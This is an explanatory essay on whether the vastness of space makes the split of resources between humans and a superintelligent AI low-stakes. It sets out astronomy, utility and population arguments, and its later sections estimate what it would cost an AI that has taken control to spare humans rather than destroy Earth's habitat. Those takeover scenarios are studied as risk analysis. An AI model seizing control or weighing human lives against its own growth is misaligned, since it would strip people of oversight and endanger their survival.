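# Whether cosmic abundance makes the division between humans and AI low-stakes

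## The claim that plenty lowers the stakes

The abundance argument holds that the resources of space are so vast that it matters little how humans and advanced AI systems divide them, because a tiny share is enough for humans and an AI would lose little by giving it up. The AI in question is a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every task. A program that could outdo whole companies of engineers, lawyers and generals at their own work would be a superintelligence, but one that could only play chess would not, even if it beat every grandmaster.

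In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume that superintelligence will arrive and ask what would follow. They expect advanced space travel within some years, with probes that travel between galaxies at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, build factories from the material they find, and launch more probes. The resources that humans and AI have to divide would then grow from the world economy to the *cosmic endowment*, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. This includes the Andromeda galaxy but not a galaxy 30 billion light years away. Even though astronomers can see that far, space is expanding too fast for anything that leaves today to get there.

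People usually put the argument in a sentence. In full it has six premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. The resources that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach are vast.
2. A tiny share of them would make every human very rich.
3. Giving humans that share would cost a superintelligent AI almost nothing.
4. So the AI will give it, or agree to it in a bargain.
5. Humans will keep what they receive.
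6. So it matters little how humans and AI divide the resources.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Astronomers can estimate how much matter and energy is out there, and we can calculate how far a small share would go. How much the AI would lose by giving up that share depends on physics and on what the AI wants. We also have to predict whether its motives would lead it to give humans a share or agree to one, and whether humans would have the power to keep it, possibly for billions of years. The conclusion that the stakes are low also depends on a judgement about what is worth caring about. A reader can therefore accept the astronomy and still reject any later step.

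### Low stakes for whom

People who agree that the stakes are low can mean different things. They may mean that people now alive would be about as well off with a billionth of the cosmic endowment as with half of it. They may mean that the AI would achieve its own aims nearly as well after leaving humans a share as it would by taking everything. Or they may mean that the division makes little difference to the total value of the future, which includes everything good or bad that ever happens to any being, anywhere.

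Suppose humans keep the Milky Way permanently and an AI takes every other galaxy within reach. Living humans have more than they could use, and the AI has lost one galaxy out of billions. Yet almost everything in the future will happen in the AI's galaxies, so the total value of the future depends mostly on what the AI does there. That total may be enormous if the AI fills them with happy minds, but little more than what one galaxy can hold if it fills them with machinery that experiences nothing.

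*Better Futures*, the first essay in a series from the research group Forethought, makes a related distinction between surviving and flourishing. Surviving means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and flourishing is the quality of the future if humanity avoids them. A humanity that lives comfortably in a single galaxy has at least escaped extinction, but how well it flourishes is still mostly an open question.

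### Share, level and rank

A party's *share* is the fraction of the total it holds, its *level* is the absolute amount, and its *rank* is its place relative to others. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, has a joke about a man who spends the last years before superintelligence building business software and is remembered ten million years later for having "a moon 20% bigger than the rest of us". His share of the galaxy is tiny, his level is a whole moon, and his rank is first. A neighbour with an ordinary moon has practically the same share and a level one sixth lower, so the two differ mainly in rank.

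When the total grows, a party's share can fall while the amount it holds rises. If its share drops from a half to a thousandth while the total grows a millionfold, it ends up with two thousand times what it had.

How much a party minds getting a smaller share depends on what it wants resources for. A modest amount almost fully meets *satiable preferences*, and more adds little. Someone who wants never to go hungry, for example, gains nothing from a second galaxy of farmland. With *linear preferences*, each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of a person who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. The essay generally holds that self-interested preferences tend to be satisfied quickly as resources grow and altruistic ones slowly or never, though selfish preferences can also be linear, as with a collector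 who wants more galaxies simply to have them.

A party that is satisfied with limited resources can strike a very good bargain with one whose gains grow in proportion to what it gets. Forethought imagines people with everyday moral views turning the Milky Way into their idea of a utopia, while total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, take all the other galaxies. Each side gets close to the best future it can conceive. The abundance argument envisions the same bargain, with humans in place of the people with everyday views and an AI in place of the utilitarians.

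### Who uses the argument

Some people use this claim to predict that AI will leave Earth alone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this prediction common among "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. They reason that a superintelligence will have no use for Earth's resources because the solar system is so large. The version he answers also denies that anyone could make an AI care about humans, so it infers Earth's safety from the size of the solar system alone, without relying on kindness or a bargain. Yudkowsky replies that a billionaire's fortune does not mean he will send you $77. He is an opponent of the claim, and its defenders might word it more carefully.

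Others use the argument to calm worries about inequality among humans. The moon post pokes fun at well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear becoming a "permanent underclass" once AI has made their work worthless. It tells them they will be fine even if a few oligarchs capture everything, because Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, so at worst they will each own a moon, made habitable, in one of his galaxies. The powerful party here is a human, but the reasoning is the same, including the assumption that a small owner's property rights will be respected. *On Owning Galaxies* attacks the belief that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence and attributes it to a lack of imagination.

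For people who design settlements, abundance is a reason to make a deal. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* considers two rivals who each hold half of everything and expect the total to grow a thousandfold. If they split the new total evenly, each has 1,000 times what it began with. If one grabs 90%, it has 1,800 times its old holding and the loser still has 200 times. The essay measures worth on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling counts the same. The even split is then worth about ten doublings to each side, and grabbing 90% adds less than one more. A rival who starts a war for that extra gain risks losing the ten doublings it could have had by splitting evenly.

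Logarithmic utility alone does not show that plenty lowers the stakes. On a logarithmic scale, going from $100 million to $200 million is worth as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000, though the essay concedes that most people would care far more about the smaller gain. Its case rests on how the outcomes look to the rivals today, before the growth has happened, and it takes those rivals to be people, firms and states. The reasoning extends to humans and AI only if the AI also values additional resources less as it gets more of them, or has something to fear from a fight.

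Bostrom and colleagues draw a policy aim from similar arithmetic. It hardly matters whether a poor state gives 0.1% of its income in foreign aid or nothing, since neither achieves much. But if a state were so rich that 0.1% would buy everyone in the world an excellent life, the difference between giving 0.1% and nothing would be enormous, while the difference between 0.1% and 10% might not matter so much. They therefore want policy to concentrate on keeping the figure above zero, a goal they call *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. Their position is more guarded than the optimists', because they consider the division low-stakes only among outcomes in which everyone gets something, and they want to secure the gift in advance.

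In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds whose claims to resources might be stronger than any human's. The division would be easier to settle if a very small share were enough for humans.

### How much there is to divide

The nearest large resource is the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, put its output at 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and describe how a civilisation might capture most of it with a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of light collectors around a star. In their design, machines take Mercury apart and turn half of its mass into mirrors, on average half a millimetre thick, that orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance. Each batch of mirrors powers the mining for the next, so the work speeds up. On their assumptions, the machines finish taking Mercury apart in 31 years.

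Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of this light, which agrees with MIRI's figure. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of 6,400 kilometres on an imaginary sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometres, and the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That fraction of the Sun's output is 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, which *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) rounds to 2 × 10¹⁷.

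Humans use far less than that. According to Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, the world consumed about 620 exajoules of primary energy in 2024, counting fuels as well as electricity, or an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts. That is about one part in 8,600 of the sunlight reaching Earth and one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output.

Beyond the Sun, the estimates are larger and much less certain. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Cosmic endowment*, puts the number of reachable stars at about 4 × 10²⁰. Bostrom and colleagues give a lower range, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. Ord's estimate is higher, at about 20 billion galaxies with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, but it is an upper limit that would require travel at the speed of light. The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 100,000.

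Probe speed accounts for a good deal of the gap. A craft that keeps up a tenth of the speed of light gets a tenth as far as light does, and because volume grows with the cube of distance, it has only a thousandth as much matter within its range. Keeping up speed is itself hard, since the expansion of space slows down anything that coasts. Armstrong and Sandberg assume probes that get one push at launch and then drift. Ord's calculation lets a craft stop along the way and accelerate again. The difference is large at low speeds:

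| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Distance if the probe coasts (billion light years) | Galaxies within reach if it coasts | Distance if it holds its speed (billion light years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | 8.3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 13.2 |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 16.3 |

The two papers' galaxy counts also differ. Armstrong and Sandberg include only "bright" galaxies, about 170 billion in the observable universe, while Ord uses a newer survey that implies 400 billion.

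Cosmic expansion also sets an outer limit on what can be reached. In the standard model of cosmology, light leaving today can never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calculates that less than 5% of the galaxies we can currently observe are still within reach, and that about three more become unreachable each year. These limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. If its density varies enough, the reachable region could be a very different size.

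Other civilisations may also take part of Earth's endowment. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the observable universe holds no other intelligent civilisations. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) instead models civilisations that each expand until they meet another or cosmic acceleration stops them. How much Earth would lose depends on what fraction of civilisations at humanity's stage go on to expand, which is unknown. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light, launched two billion years ago, could by now have reached the Milky Way from more than 2.5 million galaxies. The lack of any sign of such probes is some evidence that civilisations that send them are rare, but Armstrong and Sandberg leave the explanation open.

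A count of stars is only a rough measure of usable wealth. Ord estimates that about 98% of all matter is dark matter or thin plasma between the galaxies, which a civilisation may never find a way to use. But stars give off less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter spiralling into a black hole can give off 5.7%. A civilisation could therefore get more than fifty times as much energy by feeding stars to black holes as by collecting their light with a Dyson swarm.

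## What a tiny share would buy for humans

The second premise of the abundance argument is that a tiny share would make every human very rich. That depends on what is being divided. Yudkowsky estimates that 4 × 10²⁰ stars are reachable. A trillionth of them is 400 million, or about a twentieth of a star for each of 8.2 billion people. If all the stars shone as brightly as the Sun, each person would have about a trillion times the power that the whole of humanity uses now. Most stars are dimmer, but correcting for that would cut the figure only several-fold. Even with the lowest estimate, 10¹⁸ stars, the same share would give each person more than two billion times humanity's present power consumption.

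A trillionth of the Sun's output is a much more modest gift:

| What humans receive | Power per person | Multiple of today's 2.4 kW |
|---|---|---|
| A trillionth of the Sun's output | 46 kW | 19 |
| A billionth of the Sun's output | 46 MW | 19,000 |
| A trillionth of 4 × 10²⁰ Sun-like stars | 1.9 × 10²⁵ W | 8 × 10²¹ |

If the share in the top row shrank by another factor of twenty, the average person would have slightly less energy than today. The share in the bottom row could shrink by a factor of 10²¹ and still leave everyone with more energy than they have now, provided they could use it where it is. Nearly all of these stars are at least millions of light years away.

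### What the energy could do

Carl Shulman, who wrote *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* with Bostrom, has estimated what a budget between the top two rows could power. In their interview, Wiblin and Shulman discuss a world that captures 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth, enough for about a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on 100. If computers and robots become as efficient as biology, a million watts can power 50,000 brains' worth of AI or 10,000 human-sized robots.

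Shulman then estimates what this mental labour would cost at today's wages. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour, and an AI that never sleeps or retires would work all 8,760 hours of the year, so one brain's worth of skilled labour would cost close to $1 million a year. Fifty thousand brains' worth would cost about $50 billion a year for each human being. The rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much energy.

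The estimate depends heavily on energy efficiency. Shulman treats Nvidia's H100 chip as roughly comparable to a brain in computing power, but the chip draws up to 700 watts. At that rate, a megawatt would run about 1,400 brain equivalents, worth a little over $1 billion a year, which is still a fortune for one person.

A bigger difficulty is that $50 billion is what the labour would cost now, while it is scarce. People once worked as "computers", doing sums by hand, and machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic for very little money. Shulman points out that this has not made anyone billions of times richer, because the other things that arithmetic has to be combined with did not grow as fast. Some goods also improve little however much effort goes into them. He guesses that an economy a trillion times larger might extend local weather forecasts by about a week. Other goods would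 become available for the first time. Human workers cannot give every child a private tutor and carer around the clock, because the carers have children too, but a household with thousands of robots could easily spare one.

### Three ways to value more

So a trillionth of the cosmic endowment would make people rich in any ordinary sense. But the abundance argument works only if they would also have little reason to want half instead. That depends on how the value of resources to a person grows with the amount, *x*, measured here in watts.

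With logarithmic utility, *U* = log₂ *x*, each doubling adds one unit. Going from today's 2.4 kW to a trillionth of the endowment takes about 73 doublings, and going from there to half takes another 39. Someone with this utility function who already held the trillionth would accept a one-in-three chance of falling back to 2.4 kW for a two-in-three chance of getting half, so the division is high-stakes for them.

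A bounded function can give the opposite answer. One example is *U* = *x* / (*x* + *k*), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, where *k* is the amount that gets a person halfway. If *k* is a megawatt, a trillionth of the endowment gets a person so close to 1 that they should refuse the same gamble even if the chance of losing were one in a billion billion. But someone who plans engineering on the scale of a solar system might need the output of a whole star to get halfway, and a twentieth of that falls far short.

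With linear utility, *U* = *x*, a half is worth 500 billion times as much as a trillionth.

| Utility function | Part of the gain from today's level to a half that a trillionth already provides |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 65% |
| Bounded, halfway at one megawatt | All but 5 parts in 10²⁰ |
| Bounded, halfway at one star | 5% |
| Linear | 2 parts in a trillion |

Only one row supports the claim that the division hardly matters to humans. For that row to apply, people's wants must have a limit, and a small amount must be enough to bring them close to it.

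Research on income and happiness supports a logarithmic relationship, at least over the range of incomes people now have. In surveys, people's ratings of their own lives rise by roughly the same amount with each doubling of income, both between countries and within them. Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth published opposite findings on whether everyday mood stops improving at high incomes. In 2023 they reanalysed the data with Barbara Mellers and found that mood keeps rising with income for most people, and levels off above about $100,000 a year only among the least happy fifth.

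Extending this curve to galaxies would be a mistake. Going from $10,000 a year to $1 million takes fewer than seven doublings, and the trillionth is 73 doublings away. If each doubling added a quarter of a point to a person's rating of their life out of ten, 73 of them would add 18 points. At some level of wealth, the curve must flatten or people must start using the scale differently, and we can't learn from surveys where that happens. Part of the measured gain may also come from being richer than one's neighbours, which a general rise in wealth would not provide. Everyone surveyed also expected to die within about a century. Money now buys a few extra years at most, so the data don't measure how much people would value another million years.

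### Years of life

The main objection to the premise comes from this last gap. Extra living space stops improving your life fairly soon, but extra years might not. Suppose that ageing has been cured, or that people run as software, and that keeping a person alive and comfortable takes a constant power *P*. A store of energy *E* then lasts for *E* / *P*, so a thousand times the energy supports a life a thousand times as long. Someone who wants only an endless supply of pleasant, ordinary days, and values each extra day as much as the last, therefore has linear preferences over resources, even though their wants seem easy to satiate.

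The Sun has about five billion years of normal burning left. A person who owned a twentieth of such a star, stored all its light and lived on one megawatt would have enough energy for about 10²⁹ years. If humans received half of the endowment instead of a trillionth, the same person would have enough for about 5 × 10⁴⁰ years. Some object that the owner of the smaller share would die far sooner, however comfortably they lived until then.

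The same reasoning applies to a person who would rather spend the energy on a larger or faster mind. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that goods and services are the wrong measure of resources for a superintelligence, because the only lasting limits are available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe. Humans who lived long enough, or thought on a large enough scale, would reach those limits too.

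Accidents could kill people long before their energy ran out, though backups would make this much less likely. With a one-in-a-billion chance of destruction each year, a person would survive for a billion years on average and leave nearly all of a 10²⁹-year energy store unused. If that person instead had four copies, each with the same risk and each replaced when lost, the chance of losing all four in the same year would be only about 10⁻³⁶. This figure assumes that nothing can destroy the copies together, but a war or a shared design fault could.

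Memory is a more serious problem for the proportional rule. A mind of fixed size has a finite number of possible states, so over a long enough life it has to forget or repeat itself. If it instead grows in proportion to its age, and uses energy in proportion to its size, the energy needed to reach age *T* rises with *T*². Then 500 billion times the energy gives only about 700,000 times the lifespan, which is still an enormous gap but much smaller than the simple calculation gives. A way around the second law of thermodynamics would remove the objection, since energy would never run out, but we can't count on finding one.

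It is also unclear how much anyone would care about the year 10²⁹. A 90-year-old who wants to live to 91 may have no view about a time so distant, and it is hard to say whether whoever was alive by then would be the same person in any sense that matters today. The premise holds as worded, because a person with 10²⁹ years ahead is very rich, but the objection still gives reason to doubt that people would have no serious use for more.

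### Who gets the galaxies in *AI 2040*

This disagreement has already come up over a concrete plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). In this scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. People in the scenario are rich well before anyone settles space. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the project, AI-driven growth pays for a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 per person a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

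An epilogue and a separate supplement on space governance cover the division of space. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared that talk of auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

In the epilogue, claims to space resources are widely distributed and people can sell them. An equal split of the 20 billion reachable galaxies in Ord's upper estimate would give each person between two and three. Many people would rather have something they can use on Earth, so they sell their claims to those who are already wealthy, and the distribution of wealth just before superintelligence permanently determines who owns the cosmos. The epilogue treats the resulting permanent underclass, rich by the standards of 2026, as a tolerable flaw in an otherwise wonderful future. All the owners here are human, but the abundance argument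 relies on the same defence for a division between humans and AI. The longevity objection applies directly to this defence, since a person with one galaxy could run out of energy a thousand times sooner than a person with a thousand.

Some critics want to make the shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell their allocation, pledge it as collateral or lease it out for a thousand years. The law already restricts some assets this way: Americans cannot sign over their Social Security benefits, and most countries forbid the sale of organs. The critics cite Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and a few owners had control within a decade. Ownership of galaxies could become concentrated in the same way, because if billions of people sell at once the price will be low.

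A ban on selling blocks trades that would leave both sides better off. Someone who has no interest in their galaxy and badly wants a house by the sea can't trade one for the other. The supplement considers a milder rule, a waiting period before anyone may sell, and calls even that somewhat paternalistic. The ban seems fussy if a galaxy is a luxury, but if it is most of a person's future life, selling it looks more like selling oneself into slavery, which the law forbids even when the seller is willing.

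The other proposal is to allocate space in stages, so that later generations could correct an early mistake. The supplement suggests handing out 10% of the resources now, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. A more cautious version would allocate only the region within 1,000 light years of Earth now and leave each further 1,000-light-year-thick shell to some future competition or civic process. That first region holds very roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people, which is plenty to start with and a tiny fraction of the whole.

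Staging would also weaken an incentive that worries both sides, because there is less to grab if most of space stays open. The supplement warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide the division, they will spend the approach to superintelligence competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce its risks. Its critics answer that letting money buy galaxies gives people the same reason to grab as much as they can beforehand.

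### How growth uses up a surplus

All the figures so far are for a population of 8.2 billion. If the population grows at a rate *r* a year, a surplus that is *S* times what people need lasts for ln *S* / ln(1 + *r*) years. At 1% a year, a trillionfold surplus is gone in about 2,800 years. The amount in the bottom row of the first table, 8 × 10²¹ times today's power per person, lasts about 5,100 years before everyone is back at 2.4 kW. Getting half of the endowment instead of a trillionth would postpone that by only 2,700 years. In practice resources would run short sooner, because settlers cannot travel faster than light and in 2,800 years would have reached almost none of the stars in these totals.

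World population is growing at a little under 1% a year, and the rate is falling. In many rich countries, people have too few children to replace themselves. But a small group that keeps growing could still drive population growth in the long run. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a community that grows at 1% a year indefinitely, while everyone else's numbers stay constant. That community would be the majority after about 700 years.

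Technology could greatly speed up population growth. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* points out that artificial wombs and robot nannies would let a person have thousands or millions of children. Copying digital people would be faster still. Forty doublings multiply a population about a trillionfold, so a group of digital people that doubled every year would use up a trillionfold surplus in 40 years, if it could build the hardware quickly enough. Staged allocation is especially vulnerable to this growth if shares depend on population, because anyone who expects another round has a reason to make copies before it starts.

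The obvious remedy is to limit reproduction. Astral Codex Ten argues that a basic income would require some authority to cap the number of children, since otherwise one poor person could have a million of them and oblige society to support them all. A rule for copies might count all copies of a person as one holder. This would work for a while, but copies diverge as they live different lives, and after a thousand years it would be strange to treat them as one person. The rule also wouldn't stop a parent from raising a million children, none of them copies, to be loyal to the family.

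Another remedy is to give each person alive at the start a permanent endowment and make parents provide for children out of their own. Population growth then dilutes only the holdings of families that choose to grow. Large families have always broken up fortunes this way. After five generations with four children each, an heir has about a thousandth of the original. But people's wealth then depends on how many children their ancestors had. To protect children, the law could require parents to give each one at least, say, one megawatt. A parent with a twentieth of a star could then provide for at most about 10¹⁹ descendants.

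People born later would be poorer for another reason. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario with a basic income of $50,000 and, in the first years after superintelligence, investments that grow a thousandfold in a year. Anyone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later, but people born after those years never get that chance. The widest gap in wealth might then be between people alive today and everyone born later.

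Either remedy has to work wherever people settle, and other galaxies may take millions of years to learn of a breach and respond. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) discusses a suggestion from the *AI 2040* supplement that every colonising probe should carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a few basic rules on the spot. The rules would protect property and forbid destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering, and settlers would otherwise govern themselves. Simple endowments would fit these rules, since the AI would only have to protect each owner's holding and could leave families to divide it. To enforce a cap on births or a minimum endowment, the AI would also have to count the people in every colony, including those who exist only as software.

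## What leaving humans a share would cost an AI

An AI that had taken control and wanted to spare humans could give them few resources or many. It could scan people's brains and run them as software, known as *uploads*, or keep their bodies alive in shelters while it used the rest of the planet. More generously, it could leave Earth's environment fit to live in, or also give humans resources in space. According to the third premise of the abundance argument, even the generous options would take almost none of the AI's resources.

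Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed in 2023 that an AI could get between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans than by sparing them. Ryan Greenblatt made similar estimates in September 2025 in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources AIs will eventually reach, and keeping everyone as uploads might take about a trillionth.

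Feeding people would account for very little of what an AI would give up by leaving humans a share. MIRI points out that at 100 watts per person, 800 gigawatts would power all of humanity. That is two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. If growing food and running shelters took a hundred times as much, it would still be only two parts in 10¹³. Christiano and Greenblatt both think an AI would mainly lose time.

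### How sparing humans slows an AI down

Christiano expects that an AI that built industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat as a by-product, mostly by ruining the climate. Greenblatt mentions boiling the oceans and taking apart the biosphere, or the whole planet, for energy and materials. To avoid this, the AI would have to build more slowly or somewhere else. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

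In the discussion of his essay, Greenblatt said the delay could be this short if the AI built at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, paused to move people into them, and then resumed building. Leaving Earth intact and doing more of the growth in space would take longer, but he thought the delay would still be under three years and probably under one.

Neither offers an engineering model, but a simple formula shows what the delay depends on. Suppose the AI's industry doubles every *T* years, and sparing Earth makes its starting base *k* times smaller. The AI then needs log₂ *k* extra doublings to reach the same size, so the delay is *T* × log₂ *k*. If it starts with a thousandth of the industry, it needs about ten extra doublings.

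Estimates of *T* vary widely. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that factories run entirely by robots could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology, and that nanotechnology could eventually cut this to days or weeks. Ten extra doublings would take ten years at the slower rate and perhaps ten weeks at the faster one. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) also estimates that a fully automated economy would double roughly every year without further breakthroughs. So a delay of a month assumes either very fast growth or a sacrifice much smaller than a thousandfold cut.

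Energy limits how fast an economy can grow. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day. The panel takes ten days to produce as much energy as was used to build it, so an economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than that allows, even if everything else is free. Christiano thought that MIRI's views implied a delay of only hours or days, which he found implausible.

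All these figures are rough. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but have rarely worked out how difficult a Dyson swarm or nanotechnology would be to build. The estimate of a month could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But for a patient AI with no rivals, even a much larger error would hardly change the result.

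### Converting the delay into galaxies

Anything leaving Earth now can travel at most 16.5 billion light years, and this limit shrinks by about one light year every year. The reachable volume is proportional to the cube of that distance, so it shrinks each year by about three parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. The proportion is nearly the same for slower probes, down to speeds of about 2% of the speed of light.

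With a month's delay, the AI would therefore lose one part in 60 billion, and with a five-year delay, one part in a billion. Even if sparing humans delayed it by a thousand years, it would lose only one part in 5 million.

The illustrations below use Ord's rate, his 20 billion reachable galaxies and Yudkowsky's 4 × 10²⁰ stars.

| What the AI does | Part of the cosmic endowment it gives up | Delay that would cost as much |
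|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone as uploads | About 10⁻¹² (Greenblatt's guess) | 2 days |
| Keeps bodies alive in shelters | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 month |
| Preserves Earth's environment | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 month to 1 year |
| Also gives humans one star | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.4 milliseconds |
| Also gives humans a trillionth of everything | 10⁻¹² | 2 days |
| Also gives humans the Milky Way | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 months |

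The last three rows show an AI's losses beyond those from keeping humans alive, and they are surprisingly small. If an AI has already accepted a month's delay to keep people in shelters, also leaving them a trillionth of the endowment would increase its loss by a sixteenth.

The timing of such a gift matters because the Sun is worth far more to an AI that has nothing else. If humans were given the Sun at the outset, the AI would have to build its industry around another star. The nearest is just over four light years away, so the trip would take more than eight years at half the speed of light, and the delay would lose the AI nearly two billionths of the endowment. A finished Dyson swarm could power the launch of probes to every reachable galaxy in about six hours, the figure that gives Armstrong and Sandberg's paper its title. Giving up the Sun after that would mean losing one star among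 4 × 10²⁰.

An AI that waits loses starlight as well as receding galaxies, because stars keep burning. A year is one five-billionth of the Sun's remaining life. If starlight were the only usable energy and all stars were like the Sun, this would roughly double the loss from a delay. The burning matters much less if the AI can get energy from the stars' mass by feeding them to black holes.

The AI could lose even more if other civilisations are expanding too. Suppose they border the AI's territory on every side, a billion light years from Earth, and everyone expands at close to the speed of light. If the AI starts a year late, each border ends up half a light year closer to Earth, and the AI loses about 1.5 billionths of its territory. If it starts a month late, it loses about one part in 8 billion.

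But a patient AI might have reasons to wait anyway. Ord notes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in 5 billion, or improves what the civilisation does in each galaxy by the same proportion. An AI that spent ten years testing its probes before launch could protect Earth during those years without delaying the launch further.

The losses above are given as fractions. In absolute terms, a one-month delay loses about 7 billion stars, almost one for every person alive. An AI with linear preferences could use those stars, so whether it would give them up depends on how much it cares about humans.

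### The cheapest ways to keep humans

Uploads come first on the list because they need no farmland or breathable air. If computers ran a mind on 20 watts, as a brain does, all 8.2 billion people would need 164 gigawatts, about a fifth of what their bodies use. But the AI would still have to find and scan everyone before its industry killed them, which takes time, as does moving them into shelters. In discussion, Greenblatt estimated the saving at anywhere from nothing to a factor of a thousand.

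*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests an option that would take even fewer resources, in which the AI digitises everyone and waits until it is convenient to run them as software or rebuild their bodies. Once everyone was digitised, it could immediately start its industrial expansion on Earth. An AI willing to give up very little could skip the scans and later recreate some kind of humanity from genetic data and internet archives. That would preserve a future for humanity, but everyone now alive would die.

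The fact that uploads take few resources is therefore little comfort to someone who thinks a copy would be somebody else. Greenblatt counts an upload as death if the person did not consent and would still object after thinking it over. People who want to stay in their bodies need at least the shelters, and people who want forests and oceans need the AI to preserve Earth. In any of these cases, the AI would need additional resources to guard against humans who might build a rival AI.

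### Leaving a gap for sunlight

Preserving Earth also means leaving it some sunlight. MIRI estimates that an AI collecting the Sun's light with a Dyson swarm would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light by leaving a gap for Earth's share. The real gap would have to be much larger.

Collectors at Mercury's distance circle the Sun in 88 days, while Earth takes a year, so a fixed hole among them would soon point away from Earth. The AI could have each collector turn edge-on as it crosses the line between Earth and the Sun, or it could leave a permanent empty ring that covers Earth's whole orbit. If all sunlight came from a single point, the ring would have to be as wide as Earth looks from the Sun, about 0.005 degrees. *Welfare biology and AI*, an essay on what advanced AI would mean for animals, puts such a ring at about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, nearly 100,000 times the area of the moving gap left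 by turning collectors.

The Sun is also 109 times as wide as Earth. For everyone on the day side to see the whole solar disc, the gap has to let through every ray from any part of the Sun to any part of Earth. These rays fill a cone that narrows from the Sun's width to Earth's. At Mercury's distance, a little over a third of the way along, the cone is about 860,000 kilometres across. If the Sun were a point, the cone would be about 5,000 kilometres across there.

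The table shows how much of the Sun's light would get past a swarm at Mercury's distance that otherwise caught everything.

| Type of gap | If the Sun were a point | With the Sun's real width |
|---|---|---|
| Moves with Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Permanent ring along Earth's orbit | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻³ |

A plain moving gap lets through about 30,000 times as much light as Earth receives, and a permanent open ring lets through about 0.7% of the Sun's output. Nearly all of that light misses Earth. The AI could catch it with a second set of collectors beyond Earth's orbit, which would reduce its loss to roughly 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output.

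The outer collectors would send some heat back towards Earth, but probably not much. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculates that a partial sphere 2.13 times as far from the Sun as Earth could turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity while warming Earth by less than 3 °C. Catching the 0.7% would take a much smaller structure.

The AI could also close the gap and use mirrors to send Earth its light, as the online discussion *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* mentions. The mirrors would only have to light Earth, so they would waste far less sunlight than a gap.

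Even the most wasteful design takes little from an AI that expects to reach other stars. If losing 0.7% of the light slowed all of Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year construction plan by the same proportion, the delay would be under three months. In practice it would be much shorter, because the swarm blocks little light until near the end. According to *Welfare biology and AI*, Earth's sunlight would hardly change for the first 27 years of that plan, and most of the loss would come in the last two or three years. Without a gap or mirrors, the surface would then freeze within months.

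A comment on *On eating the sun* argues that an AI's main loss would come from not bulldozing Earth immediately for industry. The figures support this for a lone, patient AI, which would lose far less by giving up the sunlight than by giving up a month of growth.

### When the price is no longer small

Greenblatt names three conditions under which a very small motive to keep humans alive would not be enough, and gives them a combined probability of about 20%. One is that the AI is impatient, so it would lose much more than a millionth of what it cares about if it were delayed by a month.

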